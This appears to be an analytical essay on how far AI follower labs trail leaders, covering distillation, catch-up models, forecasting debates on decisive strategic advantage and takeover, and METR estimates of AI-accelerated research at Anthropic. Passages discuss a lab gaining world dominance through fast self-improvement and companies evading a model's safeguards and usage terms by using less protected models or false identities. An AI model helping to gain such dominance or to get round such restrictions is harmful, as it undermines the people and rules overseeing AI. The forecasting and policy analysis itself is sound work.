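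Long delays between training and release have happened before. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. The lag may therefore appear to have shrunk since 2023 partly because leaders changed how long they hold their models back, although Cloutier and colleagues doubt that this explains the fast catch-up of the latest period.

### Overtaking among companies with similar resources

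No follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has clearly taken the overall lead. Companies with comparable resources often pass one another, as OpenAI passed Google when it built on Google's transformer.

#### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Cloutier and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google competed for the top scores on reasoning benchmarks in 2024 and 2025, while Anthropic concentrated on programming. Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. By August 2026, the company had added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue.

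Benchmarks mostly did not show this change of leader. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's tests, but Opus 4.5 was more reliable in use, and Anthropic had better software for giving the model tools and managing its work. OpenAI's competing product, Codex, was cruder, and OpenAI was also spending time on other projects, such as a web browser.

Extra compute doesn't explain Anthropic's success, because OpenAI spent more on compute in 2025. Observation probably helped Anthropic catch up in reasoning models, if the rumour that it reimplemented them within two weeks of o1's announcement is true. But Anthropic couldn't have copied a successful coding agent from OpenAI, which didn't yet have a better one. It took the lead through its own product work and its decision to concentrate on coding.

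The case also shows the limits of observation for a company that has fallen behind. OpenAI's engineers could use Claude Code from the day it came out and had the compute and skill to imitate it, but OpenAI was still behind at the end of the year. By July 2026 it had almost caught up on general benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Sol one point below Fable 5.

#### Google's return

Google has retaken the lead more than once. Its Gemini 3 Pro passed OpenAI's GPT-5 in November 2025, with 153.5 points to 150.0 in the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026. OpenAI retook the lead 23 days later with GPT-5.2, at 153.7. In February 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, slightly more than GPT-5.3-Codex, and two weeks later OpenAI passed it with GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.7.

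Most of these differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so they show that Google was back in the top group but not that it was clearly the best. Google didn't stay there continuously. In July, Moonshot, which had far less compute, passed Google on the Artificial Analysis index when its Kimi K3 scored higher than any Google model. By December, Google again had models in the top ten and Moonshot had none.

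All three causes probably contributed to Google's return. OpenAI's o1 had shown that training a model to reason was worthwhile, so Google could invest in it with less risk. Google also had earlier work to build on, since every major company was already publishing research on related methods by mid-2024, and it had the chips and engineers to act quickly. The scores don't measure how much each cause mattered.

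#### xAI

xAI, which started in 2023, is the clearest example of a company using compute to catch up. Its Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in July 2025, level with OpenAI's o3, which had come out three months earlier. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that training Grok 4 took 5×10^26 operations.

OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later. It scored 150.0 with an estimated 6.6×10^25 operations, about an eighth as many as xAI used. If these estimates are roughly right, xAI's compute brought it close to the leaders despite its less efficient methods, but OpenAI stayed ahead because its methods were better.

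### What a lag can't show about copying

A follower that is five months behind may have copied the leader's methods or found its own, and the speed at which it catches up doesn't settle which. scaling01 found that since about August to October 2025, Chinese developers had improved faster than US ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having less compute. If they had been making the same advances a few months later, their progress should have followed the same curve as the US companies', with a delay. Their faster improvement might mark the start of large-scale distillation.

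But the same pattern could appear without distillation. Catching up may be easier than leading because the leader has shown which direction to take. Developers can also train for the skills the index measures. And scaling01 looked closely at Moonshot and Zhipu, the two Chinese companies that had improved fastest, and they may have done so because they made risky choices that worked. scaling01 doesn't consider the calculation a good estimate of when distillation began.

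Better evidence would come from a skill that followers could not easily observe. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 comes fairly close to providing it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could build complete cyberattacks on its own, but gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 was also strong at this. SemiAnalysis was writing about GLM-5.3 by 21 August, so Zhipu needed less than five months from Anthropic's announcement.

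Since Fable 5's safeguards had blocked Zhipu's requests about cybersecurity, the company probably did much of the work itself. But it knew from Anthropic's announcement that the skill was achievable, and nobody outside Zhipu knows how much it learned from the less protected models it used instead.

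## What happens to the gap if progress speeds up or the leader slows down

The lags measured so far come from years when the leaders kept advancing and the followers kept observing them. They don't directly show what would happen if AI began to improve many times faster, perhaps because AI systems were doing the research, or if the leaders deliberately slowed down. Forecasters have mostly argued about the faster case, in which a lead of a few months might become decisive or shrink to almost nothing.

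### Bostrom and Christiano on short leads

Bostrom's view depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. According to KatjaGrace, he starts from past technology races, in which the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A lead of that size would hardly matter if takeoff lasted decades, but if it lasted days, the leader could finish before anyone else began.

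Even a follower that starts its takeoff before the leader has finished can end up far behind. Suppose the leader needs four months to double its capability, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the follower goes through the same stages three months later. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is 1.7 times as capable as the follower. Less than four months later, after its fifth doubling, it is 12 times as capable, although the lag is still three months.

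Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied in a guest contribution to Grace's reading group on the book. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the world before a small group can use them to dominate. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's size. The group also has a reason to sell or license its technology, which is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become roughly 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world.

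The jump Christiano considered unlikely, a 10,000-fold increase from $1 billion, would bring spending to $10 trillion. That jump is now smaller, because OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which would have to grow only 200-fold to reach the same sum. It is also much more than a leader needs to stay ahead of one rival.

A reader called diegocaleiro objected that a project wouldn't need half the world's output, since controlling a well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of every country in the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A project could also steal resources instead of earning them. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than to let it seize theirs. He saw more risk in a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research suddenly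 became most of what the world valued, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%.

Grace added that a leader would find it hard to pull away until its AI reached what Bostrom calls the "crossover", the moment when a system's own work begins to account for most of its improvement. Before then, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving at a similar speed.

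### Whether access to the leader's code would close the gap

The reading group also discussed a follower that can see much more than an ordinary customer can. One reader, Larks, understood Bostrom to be arguing that a project with access to a rival's code would still need months to change its approach, and asked why the project couldn't run the code straight away. Larks added that anyone able to monitor a rival that closely would probably be a government, and could afford a team to reverse-engineer whatever the rival had disguised.

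Daniel Filan suggested two reasons for delay. The follower might take a while to accept that its own technology wouldn't win, and the leader's code might be written for different computing resources. Another reader, pcm, pointed out that Bostrom's page mentions only close monitoring, not code. Larks conceded that Bostrom may have meant something less than full access.

Today, how soon a follower could run the leader's model depends on whether it obtains the training code or the finished weights. The code would show it how the leader built the model, but it would still need the data, the chips and perhaps three months for a training run. With the weights, it could run the model at once if it had enough suitable chips. In the example of shrinking doubling times, the follower is three months behind, so one that obtained only the code could lose another three months while it trained.

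### Hanson and Yudkowsky on architecture and content

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated where a leading AI project's advantage would come from. Hanson thought minds are powerful mainly because of how much they know. Since knowledge builds up piece by piece in many places, and projects can trade and copy it, he expected projects that shared their knowledge to outpace one that worked alone.

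Yudkowsky thought a better architecture could matter far more. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could learn to do things no other ape can. He also doubted that AI systems with different designs could easily share knowledge. If he was right, a project that found the right design would gain little from trade, and its rivals could use little of what it knew.

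On that last point, language models have turned out closer to what Hanson expected. They can pass on knowledge as text, which a model of almost any design can train on. For example, training on answers written by DeepSeek's R1, a mixture-of-experts model, greatly improved Alibaba's dense Qwen models. Patel and Han's finding that better data saved more compute than better recipes also supports Hanson.

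The transformer gives Yudkowsky's view some support, because its advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. But Google published the design, and every major developer adopted it. To gain a lasting lead from an architecture, a project has to both find it and keep it secret. The same is true of content, such as training tasks, rewards and hidden reasoning. Leaders could share these fairly easily but choose not to, so Hanson's prediction that sharers would win has not been fully tested.

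### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that a short lead could be decisive even without a sudden takeoff. He accepted a forecast associated with Christiano, that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's could have conquered the world during or after the Industrial Revolution. If progress were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give the same advantage, and technology companies quite often have leads of that length.

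No country achieved this during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo attributed that to spies having a whole economy to steal from and decades to do it. An AI company can keep its ideas inside one organisation, and would need to do so for only a few years or months. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than AI research.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rivals find 10 ideas a year, which puts the leader three years ahead. If the rivals speed up to 100 ideas a year, the same 30 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. The leader would need 300 secret ideas to stay three years ahead.

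Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car reaches each point three seconds after the first. If most of the acceleration came from a strong wind behind both cars, the distance would grow only slightly and the lead in seconds would shrink sharply. The wind stands for public research. His example is a leader that makes 10% of its discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from ideas available to everyone.

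This correction removes his reason for expecting a three-year lead to last. He still thinks a decisive advantage is probably more likely with AI than in earlier periods, because leaks won't speed up as much as research. But he is unsure whether this fully offsets the fact that leads are shrinking. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war, though he still doubted a company could.

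### A model of catching up

An economic model from the 1960s shows that the effect of faster progress on the gap depends heavily on whether copying speeds up too. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) reasoned that better-educated American farmers took up new techniques sooner because education helps people judge which new ideas are worth adopting. In their model, the technology in use catches up with the best technology known at a speed that depends on education and on the size of the gap between the two.

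The same equation can describe a follower with methods at level A and a leader with methods at level T:

rate of change of A = φ × (T − A)

Here φ is the speed of imitation. With φ = 3, the follower would close half of the gap in under three months and 95% of it in a year if the leader stood still. But the leader improves at a continuous rate g, so T is proportional to e^(g × time).

When the follower is far behind, it has a lot to copy and improves faster than the leader. As it gets closer, it has less to copy and slows down, until both improve at the rate g. From then on, the follower's level rises by g × A a year:

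g × A = φ × (T − A)

A / T = φ / (φ + g)

The lag L is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. In that time the leader's level grew by a factor of e^(g × L), which must equal T/A:

L = ln(1 + g/φ) / g

If methods improve sixfold a year, g is ln 6, or 1.79. With φ = 3, the follower settles at 3/4.79, or 63%, of the leader's level, 3.1 months behind. The table shows what happens if the leader speeds up. At ten times the speed, an extreme case, methods improve sixfold about every five weeks.

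| Leader's pace | φ | Follower's level | Lag | Months the leader would have needed at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold a year | 3 | 63% | 3.1 months | 3.1 |
| Twice as fast | 3 | 46% | 2.6 months | 5.3 |
| Ten times as fast | 3 | 14% | 1.3 months | 13 |
| Ten times as fast | 30 | 63% | 0.3 months | 3.1 |

If progress becomes ten times faster but imitation does not, the lag falls by more than half, to 1.3 months, while the follower drops from 63% of the leader's level to 14%. In those 1.3 months, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 13 months at the old pace. If imitation also becomes ten times faster, the follower returns to 63% and the lag falls to about ten days. This illustrates Kokotajlo's condition that a faster pace helps the leader only to the extent that leaks, distillation and independent rediscovery fail to keep up with it.

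The follower can never pass the leader in this model, because it stops improving when it has nothing left to copy. If it also does its own research, which improves its methods at a rate r without the leader's help, its level settles at φ/(φ + g − r) of the leader's. By Tadepalli's formula, a follower with equal staff and a tenth of the research compute would improve through its own research at 35% of the leader's pace, which would put its level at 72% of the leader's instead of 63%. It would catch up only if r equaled g, and pass the leader only if r exceeded g.

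Nelson and Phelps also describe a simpler model in which each new technique reaches the follower after a fixed delay. With a delay of three months, the follower would have 64% of the leader's level today, almost the same as in the previous model. But if the leader progressed ten times as fast and the delay stayed at three months, the follower would have only 1%. We can't tell which model is right by observing today's gap, even though their forecasts are very different.

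Imitation probably involves some work that AI can speed up and some that it can't. AI could help a follower collect answers, analyse them and write training code much faster. It would do less to speed up a training run, which requires chips, or the construction of a data center. As the leader speeds up, the delay that AI can't shorten leaves the follower further behind.

A faster leader also makes imitation more rewarding. At today's pace in the table, copying 10% faster would raise a follower's level by 3.5%. If the leader were ten times as fast, the same improvement would raise the follower's level by 8%. Followers would therefore have more reason to invest in distillation and espionage during a takeoff, and leaders would have just as much reason to stop them, so φ would be unlikely to stay the same.

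Measured lags suggest imitation may be slower than φ = 3. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range 4 to 14). If slow imitation caused the whole lag, φ would be about 1 and the follower's methods would be at 36% of the leader's level. But Chinese companies also have less compute, which accounts for some of the lag, so they must be copying methods faster than φ = 1 implies.

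### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

The best evidence that a leader has begun to speed up comes from METR, which studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear specifications.

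Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If all the leading developers have sped up together, Anthropic hasn't necessarily gained on OpenAI or Google.

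*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

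Part of the acceleration is visible only in unreleased models. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) The public models alone could suggest steady progress apart from one jump with Mythos. Followers see only the public models, so they may underestimate how fast the leader is moving.

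Kwa, in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, tries to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff get done, using the company's reported figures for the second quarter of 2026. Writing code is only part of research. If coding took half of a project's time and AI didn't speed up the rest, even instant coding could only double the number of projects finished. Researchers may be able to finish more by choosing projects that need more code and less of everything else, but those projects may be less valuable. One reader reported that easier coding let their team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. Kwa, who works at METR, says some colleagues disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

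Some forecasters expect AI to do much more of the work of AI research soon. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

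Suppose the leader's pace doubles from 15 to 30 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while a follower with φ = 1 copies no faster than before. In the catch-up model, the lag shrinks from about seven months to five, but the capability gap grows from 9 points to 13. Someone who tracked only the lag would wrongly conclude that the follower was catching up.

### Who gains when AI does the research

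Automated research could help the leader in two ways. A better model speeds up work on the next one, as in the RAND simulations in which the lead always grew. Automation also makes compute more important, because the AI systems doing the research run on chips.

Tadepalli's formula gives the size of this second effect. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute progresses at 35% of the leader's pace only because it has as many human researchers. If equally good AI systems did all the research at both companies, the follower could run only a tenth as many, so its labour would also fall to a tenth of the leader's. With the formula's exponents for labour and compute, its pace would be 0.1^0.55 × 0.1^0.45, or 10% of the leader's. Skilled staff, the one input a follower could match cheaply, would no longer help it.

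The calculation assumes that human researchers contribute nothing, which isn't true yet, and the exponents are uncertain. Followers could also spend a larger share of their compute on research. But automation should still make it harder for a follower with few chips to surpass the leader through its own ideas.

Selling access to the model narrows the gap. Suppose a leader uses each generation of its model to build the next, and releases the third. A follower that buys access to the third can use it to help build a fourth, without having paid for the research behind the first two. Both companies then start work on the fourth generation with help from the same model. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and could use the model without restrictions, it might even finish first.

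Something like this may have begun, if Anthropic is right that Alibaba used Claude for research on new architectures. But the leader's terms may forbid using its model to develop competing ones, though Anthropic's accounts of false identities suggest that a ban alone won't stop a determined customer. The leader can also limit how much each customer uses. This could be effective because automated research may need thousands of copies of a model working for weeks, which is harder to disguise than a few million scattered questions. Peter Wildeford, also quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies run their own models with about 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do.

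The leader could also keep its best model internal, leaving the follower to do research with an older one. If the leader held each model back for six months, and models were improving fast enough to double the speed of research in that time, the follower's AI researchers would always be half as fast as the leader's, even with equal compute. But the leader would lose the revenue it needs to buy chips, which was Christiano's reason for expecting technology to spread. It is unclear whether investors would make up the difference for long. If several developers were nearly tied for the lead, each would also have to worry that another would release a comparable model first.

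### What a slowdown by the leader would do

A leader might slow down to make its systems safer, or because a government required it to. If the leader's progress stopped, the follower in Nelson and Phelps's model would eventually catch up, however slowly it imitated the leader. With φ = 1, the follower would halve the remaining gap about every eight months.

That calculation treats all of the follower's progress as imitation. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how much of it actually is imitation. They want US companies to be able to slow down together even without an agreement with China. They argue that the current lag doesn't show whether this is safe, because that depends on how the gap would change once the US companies slowed.

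They divide the capabilities of Chinese models into two kinds. *Homegrown* capabilities come from China's own compute, talent and data. *US-derived* capabilities come from smuggled chips, distillation, reinforcement learning tasks bought from US suppliers, espionage, returning staff, and using US models to speed up research.

A follower whose lag stays constant is progressing at the leader's pace. Suppose it is seven months behind when the leader slows down. If the follower then progresses at p times the leader's former pace and the leader at q times that pace, the follower catches up after 7/(p − q) months, provided p is greater than q.

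| Follower's pace after the slowdown | Leader stops | Leader continues at half its former pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 months | 14 months |
| 75% | 9 months | 28 months |
| 50% | 14 months | Never; the lead stays the same |
| 35% | 20 months | Never; the lead grows |

The last row shows the pace that Tadepalli's formula gives for a follower with a staff equal to the leader's, a tenth of its research compute and nobody to copy. If Chinese developers fit that description, US companies could slow to half speed indefinitely without losing their lead. If the Chinese companies' progress came entirely from their own work, US companies would lose the lead in just over a year after the same slowdown.

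Nobody has measured the homegrown share, and the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek and Moonshot developed efficient forms of attention themselves, and DeepSeek built most of what went into R1 before it could observe o1. But Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips, and Anthropic's counts of exchanges with Claude suggest that several companies valued its answers highly. Domestic and foreign contributions also overlap, since training on a leader's answers takes domestic engineers and a homegrown architecture may run on imported chips.

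The US-derived part would not disappear at once, either:

- *Chips.* A slowdown by AI developers wouldn't stop Nvidia from making chips or smugglers from moving them. If US companies bought fewer chips, more might be available to everyone else.
- *Distillation.* Followers could continue to train on the leaders' existing models until they had learned most of what those models could teach. Distillation would therefore help them close the gap but give them much less help in going beyond it.
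- *Training tasks.* Suppliers could still sell the tasks they had already made. They would probably create fewer new ones if their largest customers stopped ordering them.
- *Espionage and returning staff.* Leaders have methods that followers haven't yet copied, and these could continue to leak for as long as the secrets remained useful.
- *Research help from US models.* This would continue at its current level for as long as followers had access. It could also take them past the leader, because they could use the leader's model to make discoveries while the leader held back.

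A follower might therefore progress almost as fast as before in the first months of a slowdown, while it still had plenty to copy, and then more slowly as it approached the leader. The table assumes a constant pace, so it probably overstates how long a follower would take to get close and understates how long it would take to get ahead.

tilmanr and Schaeffer give distillation special attention because it may contribute a lot to Chinese models and because US companies can do something about it. If leaders blocked most distillation before they slowed down, they could lower the follower's pace in advance. They would also learn how much the follower had relied on it. If the lag grew while the leaders were still moving at full speed, a slowdown would be safer than it had looked.

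Such a test would be hard to interpret. In late 2026, the gap between the best US and Chinese models on the Artificial Analysis index grew from 12 points to 18 in just over a month. Better defences against distillation could have contributed, but so could faster research at Anthropic, and the leaders had just released new models.

The gap also depends on how the leader slows down. If the leader stops selling new models but keeps developing them, followers can't learn from the new models' answers, and the real gap widens without outsiders seeing it. If it slows development but still sells everything it has, followers can keep copying it while it makes little progress. A slowdown for safety is more like the second case, unless the leader also restricts access.

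A follower that caught up with the leader would then have to explore for itself. In the earlier example with ten possible approaches, a new capability took 4.5 units when a leader had already shown roughly what worked, and 8.5 units when nobody had. With the same resources, the follower would produce new capabilities at about half the rate at which it had copied old ones. The former leader could also learn by watching the follower, and would have more compute to act on what it learned.
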